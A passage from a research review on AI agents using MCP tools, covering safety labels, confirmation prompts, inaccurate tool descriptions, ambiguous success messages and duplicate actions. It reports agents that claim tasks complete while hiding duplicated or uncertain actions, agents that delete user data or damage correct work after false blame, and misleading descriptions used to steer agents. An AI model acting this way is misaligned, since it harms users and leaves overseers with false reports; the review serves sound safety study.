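Very few providers used the labels to give a warning. `destructiveHint` was present on 65.8% of tools, but most of those were also labeled read-only, which makes `destructiveHint` redundant. It was meaningful on only 12.9% of all tools, with 3.1% labeled as able to do something destructive and 9.8% as unable to. Leaving out the dominant publisher barely changes these proportions, so they don't come from one company's template.

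Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, studied software that users install on their own machines. He drew 400 servers at random from one common type of package and tried to start each once, without repairs; only 195 ran. Of the 2,766 tools they offered, 58.8% had no labels. The comparable figure in Trofimov and Novikov's census is 26.0%, or 47.2% excluding the dominant publisher.

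Afsar's result also shows how much the choice of sample matters. In an earlier set of well-known servers he picked by hand, 41.5% of tools had no labels. A researcher who studies only popular servers will overestimate how many tools on other servers have labels.

In the random sample, 72 servers labelled all their tools, 122 labelled none, and one had no tools. A missing label is therefore mostly evidence about the developer's habits rather than the particular tool. Developers who use labels seem to give them some thought. In the census, 76.7% of the servers that had several tools and used labels gave different combinations of labels to different tools.

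### Who asks before something is deleted?

A label protects a user only if some program acts on it. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the two programs that could do so, the host and the server. The host can show the user a prompt before it forwards a call. The server can ask the user a question through the host, which MCP calls elicitation, but only if the host supports it.

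For the server side, the researchers took 1,000 code repositories from the official registry, the 200 with the most stars on GitHub and 800 drawn at random from the rest. They read the code without running it. They defined "destructive" broadly, to cover any tool that could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. A rule-based program picked out tools that looked destructive, for example because their names contained "delete" or "send". Two language models independently classified a sample of 366, and a third settled their disagreements. Of the 366, 269 were judged destructive.

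The researchers listed every tool in 40 of the repositories and found that the rule-based program had missed most destructive tools. After correcting for this, they estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server (95% interval 82% to 95%). About 70% have neither a confirmation step nor a destructive label, and about 20% have the label but no confirmation step. This split is much less certain than the 90% total.

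Most of the remaining tools, 8.9% of the total, have a confirmation step that the model can complete by itself. For instance, a tool might refuse to delete a file unless the call includes `confirm=true`, which the model can add. Fewer than 1% of destructive tools require confirmation from a person and give the model no way to bypass it.

Two human annotators checked 60 of the models' classifications. They agreed with the models on the type of confirmation for 58 tools. On whether a tool was destructive, they agreed with the models in 51 of the 56 cases where they were sure, and considered the action reversible or harmless in the other five. The models' definition of "destructive" was therefore somewhat too wide, but the models seem to have read the confirmation code accurately.

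In the 40 fully listed repositories, 319 of 1,519 tools (21%) were destructive, but only 3.1% of the tools in Trofimov and Novikov's census were labeled destructive. The samples differ, and a provider might honestly not consider sending a message destructive. Still, a host that asked the user only about tools labeled destructive would miss most of the tools it should ask about.

Yao and colleagues studied 41 popular open-source hosts. Of these, 25 were applications, such as coding agents and chat programs, and 16 were software development kits (SDKs), which programmers use to build their own agents. An AI coding agent traced what each host does with an ordinary tool call under its default settings. A second agent repeated the work for 20 of the hosts and got the same result each time.

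By default, 32 of the 41 hosts require no approval: all 16 SDKs and 16 of the 25 applications. Seven hosts prompt before ordinary calls, Qwen Code lets a language model decide, and Codex CLI uses the labels to determine whether to prompt. A destructive label changed nothing in 39 hosts, because the seven that prompt would have done so anyway and the other 32 ignored it. A read-only label has slightly more effect, because VS Code, one of the seven, skips the prompt for tools that carry it.

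This fits poorly with the March blog post, which called confirmation prompts the most common use of annotations, though that may be true among the few programs that use annotations. The result for SDKs is also less alarming than it sounds. The programmer has to add the approval step, but 12 of the 16 SDKs allow this, and their makers expect the programmer to decide.

Servers and host applications each tend to leave confirmation to the other. The developers of a server for the mapping program QGIS skip their own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Another server in the registry has a tool that deletes an entire database. The tool asks the user first if the host can pass on the question, and otherwise goes ahead. Cline, a coding agent, and LibreChat, a chat application, neither pass on such questions nor show their own prompts by default, so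 in either one the tool would delete the database without the user being asked.

This server is not unusual. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that by default try to ask the user before a destructive action. If the host can't pass the question to the user, 38 of them refuse to act, but the other 130 can still run, either immediately or once the model sets a confirmation flag.

### What if hosts acted on the labels?

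Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host application and worked out whether a person would have to approve the call. Across the 25 applications, 60.7% of pairs required no approval, after weighting the tools to represent the registry. This is close to the share of applications without an approval step (16 of 25, or 64%) because the servers rarely request approval themselves. The figure falls to 47.5% when they add seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, whose behaviour they took from the documentation.

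They then calculated the effects three changes would have. The last column of the table covers tools that the rule-based program wrongly classified as destructive.

| Change | Destructive tool runs without approval | Server refuses to act | User has to approve a harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host passes on servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless a label marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
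| Every destructive tool refuses to act unless a person confirms | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying servers' questions to the user helps little because so few servers send any. Making servers refuse calls would leave most destructive tools unusable in most applications. Servers would sometimes refuse calls the user had already approved in the host's prompt, because they can't detect that approval.

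The largest practical improvement comes from having every host prompt the user unless a tool is labelled read-only or non-destructive, which amounts to following MCP's existing defaults. The host then doesn't need providers to label dangerous tools as dangerous, as long as they don't label them as safe.

The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools that their providers have labelled harmless and that have no confirmation step of their own. Some of those labels may be sincere, since a developer could easily regard a payment or a message as "additive". The 5.4% also excludes destructive tools that the rule-based program missed. Including them raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts.

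This rule would produce many more prompts. Among harmless tools that had looked suspicious, the share requiring approval would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Ordinary lookups would also require approval if their developers hadn't labelled them. In Afsar's sample, 58.8% of tools have no labels, so a host following this rule would ask about at least that share. An extra click is a small burden for a tool that can empty a bank account, but someone who has just approved twenty weather forecasts may not read the next prompt. Yao and colleagues counted whether a person has to decide, not whether the person pays attention, and users can often turn prompts off by choosing "always allow".

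The rule would give providers a reason to label their harmless tools, which could remove many of these prompts. Unfortunately, it would also give providers of destructive tools a reason to label them "non-destructive". At present a false label gains a provider almost nothing, because almost no host acts on it. If every host did, the label would spare the provider's customers an interruption, and adding it would take no effort. Yao and colleagues assume honest servers and take the labels as they are now, so 5.4% is probably too optimistic if hosts came to rely on them. They point out that a host could skip the prompt only for tools labelled read-only. That would catch destructive tools with a false "non-destructive" label but add still more prompts, and a provider willing to lie could switch to the read-only label.

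## How often does a tool do something its description does not say?

Trofimov and Novikov's census counted safety labels without testing whether they are true. Other researchers have compared the longer text descriptions with code. In the largest comparison of individual tools, about one description in nine was wrong or too vague. Most of the faults concern what the tool is for, and hidden side effects are less common. It is much less clear how often either kind of fault misleads an agent.

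### Seven kinds of mismatch

Shi and colleagues define a mismatch to cover both a tool's function and its side effects. They distinguish seven kinds of mismatch and illustrate each with a tool for finding files.

| Mismatch | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | "Search local files by name" | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches local files only |
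| Misclaimed function | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the file |
| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | Searches by name |
| Undeclared resource use | "Search local files by name" | First builds an index of the whole disk |
| Undeclared change of state | "Search local files by name" | First gives every user of the computer full access to the folder |
| Undeclared data leak | "Search local files by name" | Also uploads the query to a remote server |

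The first four concern the tool's function and the other three its side effects, but the distinction isn't sharp. An undisclosed search of cloud storage also sends the file name to the cloud company, so it could equally count as a leak. The ambiguous description is unusual in this list because it isn't false. "Process local files" is true of a search tool, but an agent can't tell from it whether the tool might also delete something.

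### How the checker works

Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker ("DCI" stands for description-code inconsistency) to audit the tools. For each tool, it goes through five steps:

1. It finds the place in the source code where the developer registers the tool, and extracts the name, input format and description that a model would see.
2. It collects the function that runs when a model calls the tool, and follows that function's calls to others in the same project, up to three levels deep. It also lists operations that often have side effects, such as network requests and file deletions.
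3. It gives the description and the code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asks whether they agree.
4. It separately gives the model the same material and asks whether they disagree.
5. If both answers reach the same verdict, including the kind of mismatch, the program accepts it. Otherwise, it shows the model both arguments and asks for a final decision.

The program asks twice because a language model tends to find what the prompt tells it to look for. Shi and colleagues measured this on 400 real tools they had checked by hand. In the table, precision is the share of flagged tools that had a mismatch, and recall is the share of mismatches that the program flagged.

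| Questions asked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Only "do they agree?" | 95.88% | 47.21% |
| Only "do they disagree?" | 78.80% | 100.00% |
| Both, with a final decision | 96.00% | 97.46% |

The model overlooked more than half of the mismatches when the prompt asked only about agreement, even though it had the code. When asked only about disagreement, it missed none but wrongly flagged about a quarter of the accurate descriptions. An agent that reads a tool's code before using it could easily overlook mismatches too, since "does this do what it says?" is the natural question to ask.

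The recall of 97.46% is too high for the survey as a whole. The program had flagged half of the 400 tools in the sample, but only about one in nine in the survey. The reviewers found five missed mismatches among the 200 unflagged tools. At that rate, the program missed roughly 380 in the full survey, and its recall there was nearer 83%. This correction is rough because it extrapolates from only five misses.

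### What the survey found

DCIChecker audited the 17,030 tools that had a usable description, out of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. It flagged 1,907, which is 11.20% of the audited tools and 9.93% of all tools. Allowing for false alarms and missed cases, the true share of audited tools is probably about 13%, though the hand-checked sample is compatible with anything from 11% to 16%. Flagged tools appeared on 35% of the servers.

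The most common fault was overclaiming, at 35.4% of flagged tools. Shi and colleagues suggest that many developers describe features they intend to build. An undeclared side effect was the main fault in 24.8% of flagged tools, or about 2.8% of audited tools. That is a lower estimate of how many tools have undeclared effects, because each tool is counted only under its main fault, and undeclared functions, which are also things a tool does that its description omits, are counted separately.

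Only 183 servers had three or more flagged tools, but they accounted for 60% of all mismatches. Some of this may reflect size, since servers with more tools are more likely to have three flagged. But tools on the same server also tended to have the same kind of fault, probably because one developer wrote them all the same way. An agent that finds one false description on a server therefore has reason to doubt the server's other descriptions.

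Three of the real cases combine a false reassurance with an undeclared side effect. The trading tool skips the approval it promises, and the "local" PDF converter uploads the document. The third tool offers to execute SQL queries "safely" on a database of salaries, but its code runs any query without checking it, including queries that change or delete records, and makes the changes permanent.

### How far the figures reach

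The survey covers only open-source servers written in Python, the language of nearly 40% of working MCP servers. Shi and colleagues did not run the code, and a language model made all the judgements outside the hand-checked samples. Published code also doesn't show for certain what a remote server does. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study of servers on the public internet, warns that servers in production may differ substantially from their registry entries.

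The survey also doesn't measure harm. It counts a tool nobody has installed the same as one with a million users, and a stray log file the same as an uploaded contract. Shi and colleagues explain how each mismatch could mislead an agent, but they didn't observe agents using the tools.

Two other surveys found problems on a similar scale but counted different things. Li and colleagues examined 10,240 servers and found that in 1,393 (13.6%), less than 80% of what the code does matched the documentation. They ignored overclaiming, which partly explains why their figure is so much lower than the 35% of servers in the other survey. They also used the project's own documentation files, which a person reads before installing a server, as well as the text that a model sees. For example, the documentation of a server for the broker Longport doesn't mention its functions for submitting and cancelling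 orders, which could mislead the person who installs it. But if those functions are available as tools, the model would see `submit_order` in its list.

Popularity was a poor guide to how well a server matched its description. The share of servers below the 80% mark was 13.6% among projects with fewer than ten GitHub stars (which users give to projects they like), 9.4% among those with 100 to 999, and 24% among those with 1,000 to 9,999, though there were only 86 servers in that last group. Its higher share may have more to do with size than with honesty, because large projects have more functions that the documentation can leave out. The worst mismatches became rarer as popularity increased.

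Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, looked for a wider range of faults in 10,831 servers collected by March 2025. They counted 931 cases of undeclared behaviour and 773 of side effects missing from the description. They found far more cases, 3,449, where the description gave the wrong meaning for a parameter, a value the agent supplies. Such an error could be harmless or serious. If a description says that a payment tool expects dollars but the code expects cents, the agent will pay a hundredth of the right amount.

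Running a tool can reveal mismatches that a reader of the code might miss. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, examined simulated tools from benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare agents. They checked the tools' descriptions against what the tools do, mostly by calling them and comparing the simulated world before and after. Among 34 tools that change something, they confirmed seven defects. For example, the description of a tool that adds mobile data to a customer's phone line says it first checks that the line is active, but a programmer had disabled that check. When the researchers called the tool on a suspended line, it added 40 gigabytes and created an $80 bill.

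Testing can also miss defects. When the researchers planted some, their checker missed most of them, usually because none of its test calls triggered the fault.

### Do better descriptions win more use?

Wang and colleagues also studied how descriptions affect an agent's choice of tool. They kept the code of ten servers the same and wrote descriptions that were good or bad in one respect at a time. GPT-4o mini then chose among them for 1,000 user requests. It chose a tool 15.9% of the time when the description was good on accuracy and 7.1% when it was bad, a difference of 8.8 percentage points. Stating clearly what the tool was for and when to use it made a difference of 11.6 points.

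In a second experiment, they assembled ten groups of five real servers that did the same job and rewrote one server's description in each group. The model chose the server with the rewritten description 72% of the time. Their baseline was the 20% expected from random choice, and the paper doesn't compare the result with how often the model chose the same server before the rewrite.

The model never saw the code, so it couldn't have known which descriptions were accurate. It must have responded to features that accurate descriptions tend to have, such as precise details about parameters. Dishonest providers can write these too, so the result doesn't show that agents reward honest providers. Faghih and colleagues similarly found that an unsupported claim of being "actively maintained" multiplied a tool's use. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *MCPXKIT* that agents rely heavily on descriptions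 when making decisions, so an attacker can use a misleading one to steer them towards a malicious tool.

Both studies used models that are now old and measured only which tool the model picked. Neither shows what happens once an agent starts using a tool that behaves unexpectedly.

### What agents do with faulty instructions

The most direct evidence comes from agent skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent opens when a task calls for them. Fan, Wang and colleagues examined 575 skills in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) and found contradictions in about two-thirds. In some, the instructions described a feature that the script lacked, and in others, two documents named different versions of the same software.

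They then built 49 tasks, each around one real fault, and gave them to three models under three conditions: without the skill, with the original skill, and with a copy in which they had repaired only that fault. Each model attempted each task three times per condition. A program scored each attempt by the share of its checks that the agent's work passed.

| Model | Score without skill | Score with original | Score with repaired copy | Followed the fault into failure | Recovered |
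|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.534 | 0.741 | 0.877 | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.498 | 0.707 | 0.792 | 24% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.689 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 12% | 56% |

"Followed" means the agent failed a check related to the fault with the original skill but passed it with the repaired copy. "Recovered" means the fault took effect but the agent still passed those checks. In most of the remaining runs, the agent failed with both versions, avoided the faulty part, or used it without affecting the result.

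Agents read the skill in 97% of runs, so the models differed in what they did afterwards. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the fault less than half as often as Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents that recovered spent an average of 12 steps, or 28% of the run, on the wrong path.

The kind of fault also mattered. Overclaiming, where the instructions describe something the code doesn't do, was behind 41 of the 97 failures, and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed by relying on such claims half the time. When the instructions and the code contradicted each other, agents recovered in 13 of 18 runs. A plausible reason is that an agent can notice a contradiction, but may not discover a missing feature unless it checks its output for it. Overclaiming is also the most common fault in the survey of MCP tools.

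All three models still did much better with a faulty skill than with none. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 0.207 from the original skill and a further 0.136 from the repair. An agent that refused to use any document containing an error would have avoided the errors but scored lower overall, at least on these tasks, where the only penalty for a mistake was lost points.

The percentages don't show how often faulty descriptions cause failures in ordinary use. Fan and colleagues designed the tasks so that the most direct solution ran into the fault, and they made working around the skill laborious. They also used small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may recover more often. However, an agent can read a skill's scripts but usually can't read an MCP tool's code, so agents might recover less often from a false tool description than from a faulty skill.

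### Can an agent learn from a tool's behaviour?

An agent can detect some false tool descriptions from the tools' output. If it asks for the weather and receives exchange rates, it has good evidence that the description is wrong. Shi and colleagues also found a tool that is described as only repeating a message but adds a secret key from the server's settings to its reply, which an attentive model could notice. But the PDF converter may well return exactly the text that a local converter would.

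To test directly whether a model notices a false tool description, researchers could give it a tool with one, let it see several results, and then ask what the tool does. The experiment on skills comes close, but "recovered" describes the agent's output, not its beliefs. An agent might have rewritten a broken script without concluding that the instructions were false. Li and colleagues include how misleading descriptions affect agents' beliefs among their open questions.

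Some evidence suggests that models can be too trusting at this stage too. In one case in *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash called a tool named `verify_wellness_evidence` and treated its verdict as settling a question that the tool doesn't assess. This could happen even with an accurate description, because the word "verify" was enough to suggest a broader check. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 adopted a false code in 14 of 24 trials when it appeared in a tool result, but in none of 22 when it appeared in an earlier assistant message.

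Models can learn a good deal about a tool by deliberately studying it. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tools with missing or very thin descriptions. In one task, an agent played chess by choosing between tools that looked identical but suggested moves from chess programs of different strengths. A second model read the records of play and rewrote the tool descriptions, then the agent played again with the new descriptions, and the cycle repeated. Across the benchmark's three kinds of task, this method beat earlier ways of improving descriptions by 18.6% on average.

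*Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) proposes that an agent do some of this before it starts real work, by trying tools in an isolated copy of its environment. But filling a gap in a description is probably easier than correcting a false claim. The chess agents had no description that contradicted what they saw. An agent that has been given a confident but false description must first give up a belief, and it may dismiss the first odd result as its own mistake.

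Observation also teaches an agent only about effects it can see. The chess agents learned from the moves the tools played and the games that followed. If one tool had also sent every position to an outside company, the moves and games would have been the same, and the rewritten description would not have mentioned this.

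## Does a message of success or failure show what happened?

An agent can choose the right tool from an accurate description and still end up with a false belief about a particular call. Suppose it asks a payment service to pay a supplier's invoice and receives the message "success". The message could mean any of three things:

- The service accepted the request.
- The money moved.
- The right supplier received the right amount, once.

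Each can be true without the next. A bank may accept a transfer and reject it an hour later for lack of funds, or it may carry out the transfer as instructed when the agent has given the wrong account number. An error message is just as ambiguous. In the coworker case, the payment had gone through despite the error.

### Events and observations

Trofimov and Novikov's model of agent workflows keeps two separate records. One lists events in the world: the agent's attempts at an operation, the effects they produce, and any refund or cancellation that undoes an effect. The other lists what the agent's software has observed about each attempt, recorded as "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown". A workflow ends when the software commits to it, treating it as complete, or aborts it. Trofimov and Novikov then ask whether the effects that survive in the world fit how the workflow ended.

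In their main example, an agent tries to pay an invoice and gets no answer. It has four ways to bring the matter to a close:

| Agent's next step | If the payment went through | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Pay again | The supplier gets the money twice | The supplier gets the money once |
| Assume success | The supplier gets the money once | The bill stays unpaid |
| Cancel the order and request a refund | The money comes back | The agent gets a refund for a payment it never made |
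| Cancel the order without a refund | The money is gone | Nothing needs undoing |

Each step is right in only one of the two columns. In the model's terms, the four errors are a duplicated effect, a missing effect, an orphaned compensation and a residue. Trofimov and Novikov object to the blind refund even when it happens to be correct, because the agent issued it without knowing whether there was anything to refund. They don't object to a refund tool that looks for the payment first, even if the agent never learns what the tool found.

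Things can also go wrong when every message is true. For example, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, but the total is over budget. The agent cancels the hotel and finds that the flight is non-refundable, which leaves a residue. The model includes four more anomalies of this kind:

- **Premature effect:** an agent sends a job offer before the company has approved it, and the company then says no.
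- **Contaminated effect:** an agent sends invitations that name a meeting room, but the reservation belonged to another branch of the workflow, which later cancels it.
- **Conflicting effects:** two coding agents start from the same version of a file and publish incompatible changes.
- **Phantom compensation:** an agent withdraws an offer after the supplier has already acted on it.

So a success message for every step does not show that the workflow as a whole succeeded.

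### Why an agent can't always find out by checking

The obvious remedy for an unanswered payment is to look at the account history and pay again only if the payment isn't there. This works if the history is up to date and the first request has either succeeded or failed for good. But the first request may still be on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that no strategy based only on checking is safe in that case. In outline:

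1. Suppose the first request has failed for good. An agent that always gets its invoices paid must then pay again at some point, say within a time $T$ of the timeout.
2. Now suppose that the first request will go through after a delay longer than $T$. Until it does, every check gives the same result as in the first case.
3. The agent therefore does what it would have done in the first case, and pays again within time $T$.
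4. The first payment then goes through as well, so the supplier gets the money twice.

If the agent knew the longest time a request can take, it could wait that long, plus any delay before payments appear in the history, and then check the history for the payment. Few services publish such a limit. Without one, an agent that keeps waiting will never pay twice, but it may also never pay the bill.

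Trofimov and Novikov conclude that no procedure on the agent's side can both finish the workflow and rule out all four errors in the table. The provider has to help, and they list three kinds of help that would be enough.

The provider can offer a status query, but the answer has to be authoritative. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, point out that "not found" can mean that the request failed permanently, is still running, or succeeded but does not yet appear in the record. A useful status query would distinguish these three cases.

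The provider can issue a **durable receipt**, a record of the outcome that the agent can still retrieve after a lost connection. In November 2025, MCP gained an experimental feature that partly does this by giving the agent a handle for checking on a long-running task. Trofimov and Novikov note that the handle can itself get lost on the way to the agent, which moves the uncertainty one request earlier.

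Or the provider can make it safe to **repeat the request** by recognising the repeat and returning the original outcome. This usually relies on an idempotency key, which the agent sends with each attempt at the same operation. MCP's safety labels provide none of the three.

Liu and colleagues turn these points into a rule for when a retry is justified. Let $W$ be the set of possible situations that fit everything the agent has seen and everything the provider guarantees. Then

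$$\text{Justified} \iff \text{Protected} \;\lor\; \forall w \in W:\ \text{Ended}(w) \land \text{NoEffect}(w).$$

Liu and colleagues count a retry as justified only if a valid key protects it or the agent can be certain that the first attempt has ended and had no effect. A retry that meets neither condition may still turn out well if the first attempt happened to fail, but they count it as unjustified, much as Trofimov and Novikov do with the lucky refund.

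According to *Idempotent requests*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, the older version of its interface saves the first response for each key and returns it for every repeated request, even if that response was a server error. This protects the customer from a second charge, but the agent may still not know whether the first one went through. The newer version tries to complete failed or half-finished work and returns an updated response.

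Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, demonstrated the difference by crashing a test system at chosen moments. Two simple versions refused unauthorised actions but kept no lasting record of each action. They repeated an effect in 117 of 200 crashes and replays, as did a version with no safeguards. The full system, which used keys and checked the target's records after a crash, repeated none. When Xu switched off that check but left the keys in place, the system still repeated no effects, but it could not determine what had happened in any of 100 crashes that came just after an effect. The full system handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the version with no safeguards.

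### How often agents repeat an action

Li also measured how current models handle uncertain outcomes. The test environment, LIMBO, simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and keeps a hidden log of every effect. Nine models worked through everyday tasks, such as billing several customers, while Li introduced faults at chosen points. The table shows how often the six strongest models ended up with a duplicate.

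| Fault | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The action worked but the answer got lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The action worked but the server reported an error | Server error | 8% |
| The action went through 90 seconds late | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% |

Of the last two figures, only the 56% involves agents repeating an action. In the 74%, the agent sent one request and received one success message that looked truthful, and the network caused the duplicate. The two figures are sometimes wrongly combined into a claim that agents repeat uncertain actions in 56 to 74% of cases.

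Strong models rarely treated a timeout as proof of failure. They nearly always checked before repeating an action, which is why the first figure is so low. With late requests, they still caused duplicates because they checked before the action had gone through, found nothing and tried again. GPT-6 Astra produced duplicates in 25% of these runs and Grok 4.7 in 72%. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before trying again also caused a duplicate, mostly because they waited for the search results to update and not for the request to finish.

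For actions that no key protected, frontier models caused duplicates less often with no way to check (13%) than with an up-to-date record to consult (28%). When they couldn't check, they usually asked a human operator. The two figures come from different services, and Li's simulated operator always knew the answer, so they don't show that agents are better off without records. But they do suggest that an inconclusive check can give an agent false confidence.

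Li then let every service accept idempotency keys. Agents used them in 98% of runs without being told to, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents retried late requests with the original key 432 times, and none of those retries caused a duplicate. Waiting worked less well than keys when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours. A policy of waiting up to an hour avoided both duplicates and omissions in 84% of runs and took 50 minutes on average. Keys, with a small program to attach them, avoided both in 94% of runs and took a minute and a half.

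Software between the model and the service can also cause duplicates. Many programs automatically resend a request that times out. When Li added automatic resending, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, and the first timeout never reached the model.

Users would rarely have learned of the duplicates from the agents. Of the 1,279 runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete in 90%, and in 80% it both reported completion and listed no action as uncertain. Some of this was unavoidable, because an agent saw only success when the network had duplicated its request. But agents that had retried after a timeout could have mentioned the retry.

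Li created the faults deliberately, so these rates measure what happens after a fault, not how common faults are. The instructions also told agents to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, six of the models caused duplicates in 71% of runs with a late request, compared with 58% with it.

### Keys that agents lose or confuse

An idempotency key protects an agent only if the agent retries with the same key. Liu and colleagues gave models a timed-out call, a valid key and a clear statement of what the key guaranteed. In some versions they also showed a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key correctly in all 40 trials when it was the only key shown, and in 39 when the second key was described as an "Alternative key string". When the second key was described as a "Candidate recovery key", the model used the valid key correctly in 10 trials, retried with the invalid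 key in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19.

For one of the three models in the study, an unsupported label was enough to override an explicit guarantee. The two larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, made no mistakes. The study covered only four kinds of task and ran the models without extended reasoning.

Agents that write code face a further problem, because one block of code may perform several actions. If the third action fails, the agent receives an error for the whole block even though the first two have already taken effect. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, looked for naturally occurring failures of this kind in recordings of agents using AppWorld. They replayed 200 likely cases and confirmed from the database that part of the block had taken effect in 145. In 30 of the 143 cases with a clear outcome, the agent then made a harmful recovery. After adjusting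 for how they drew the sample, they estimate the rate of harmful recovery at 24.6%, with a range of 16% to 34%.

Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an effect. The others deleted something of the user's or took a new wrong action, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. In three cases the agent emptied a shopping cart that already existed when the run began. A monitor that checked only for repeated calls would have caught 41% of the harm across the whole sample. Most of the runs came from older or small models, and nearly all the confirmed cases involved one shopping app. Some of the wrong orders might have happened even without an error.

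They tried adding idempotency keys in a small pilot with the open model gpt-oss-20b. This did not noticeably reduce the harm, because the model gave the same operation a new key when it rewrote its code. Li's result was different, probably because Li tested mostly stronger models, which repeated a single call instead of rewriting a program.

Software could instead compute a key from the content of each call, so that identical calls share a key. This could have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, but in 30 runs it would also have matched actions that the task required. For example, an agent may need to clear a shopping cart and then add the same product again, which repeats an earlier call.

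A false report of failure can also cause duplicates. In the AppWorld experiment described earlier, some steps added a row to a database. Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51.25% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 3.75% after a true success message. According to the failure message, no data had changed, so adding the row again was a sensible response, but the model could have found the existing row by checking the database.

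### Wrong results without an error

Some success messages are true but misleading, because the agent asked for the wrong thing and the tool did it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studies this in a simulated airline's customer service. The agent has a written policy on which bookings it may cancel, but the cancellation tool doesn't enforce it. If a booking exists, the tool cancels it, even when the fare rules forbid that.

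The agent, running on the older model GPT-4o mini, completed only 29.6% of its runs correctly. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong and no tool had reported an error. So about half of all runs seem to have ended in a wrong database without a tool error. These include runs where the agent failed to make a required change, so not all of them were policy violations.

Reddy and colleagues then added four small programs that check each proposed change against the policy and the current database before it happens. The success rate rose to 42.0%. Almost all the gain came from one program, which in their audit blocked 161 forbidden cancellations and no permitted ones. Another, which checked baggage rules, was wrong in 40 of its 42 interventions. GPT-5.2 also attempted forbidden changes, and the same four programs raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers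 did not repeat that test.

Tools that enforce the policy themselves don't have this problem. In the same benchmark's retail tasks, trying to cancel the wrong kind of order produces an error and changes nothing, so the agent can correct itself. How much a success message proves therefore depends on what the tool checked before sending it.

A tool may be unable to check whether a request was sensible. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, agents filled in plans by choosing an option for each slot, such as a meal or venue. Of the 1,074 plans they declared finished, 393 (37%) contained a wrong choice that a success message had confirmed. The message was accurate, since the tool had stored what the agent gave it.

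The same researchers edited an agent's history to replace such a mistake with the correct choice, but left the plan itself unchanged. Another model then continued the task and got 44% of the next few slots right, compared with 50% when the history showed the original mistake. It got 66% right when the researchers left the mistake in the history and added a truthful note giving the correct choice. The false record of success therefore led to worse results than the accurate record of the mistake, even though the false record contained the right answer.

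### False claims that correct work caused harm

An agent can also be told that an action did damage when it did not. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built CAVE-BENCH, a benchmark of 365 tasks, to test whether such false reports lead agents to ruin correct work. Each task starts with correct work that the agent has either just completed and verified or inherited along with saved evidence. Someone then blames the work for a later problem without saying what to change.

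In one task, an infrastructure leader blames a website's security certificate setting for an error. The agent can see the setting and the ticket that approved it, but the evidence that would settle the matter is on the certificate provider's dashboard, which the agent can't open. Mao and colleagues designed every task so that the agent has good reason to keep the work but can't disprove the accusation. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. To measure harm, the benchmark simulates 60 secure connections to the website, all of which fail if the agent has removed the certificate setting.

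Mao and colleagues tested 14 models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The share of runs in which the agent damaged the work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. It was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share also varied with the host program. Grok 4.5 damaged the work in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode, a rival program.

Weaker models usually accepted the blame and then made the harmful change. Stronger models did less damage, but they had often found the evidence against the change before making it. In about 59% of the runs where Claude Opus 5 did damage, it had cited the evidence supporting the work before changing it. GPT-5.6 Sol removed a setting after recognising that there was no replacement certificate and that the removal would take the site off secure connections. Having just verified the work did not clearly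 protect agents from damaging it. They used the evidence less when they had just completed the work than when they had inherited it, although the average damage was about one point lower.

The source of the accusation also mattered. When the accusation appeared in the project's own files, such as a page of standing instructions, agents accepted it and made a harmful change in 39.7% of runs. A model may treat such a file as established background even though anyone with access could have written it.

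These results complicate the case for heeding warnings. An agent that wrongly believes "this tool is dangerous" loses only the benefit of using the tool, but one that wrongly believes "your change caused the outage" may delete something people depend on. If acting on a warning would be destructive, the agent needs as much evidence for it as it would for a reassurance.

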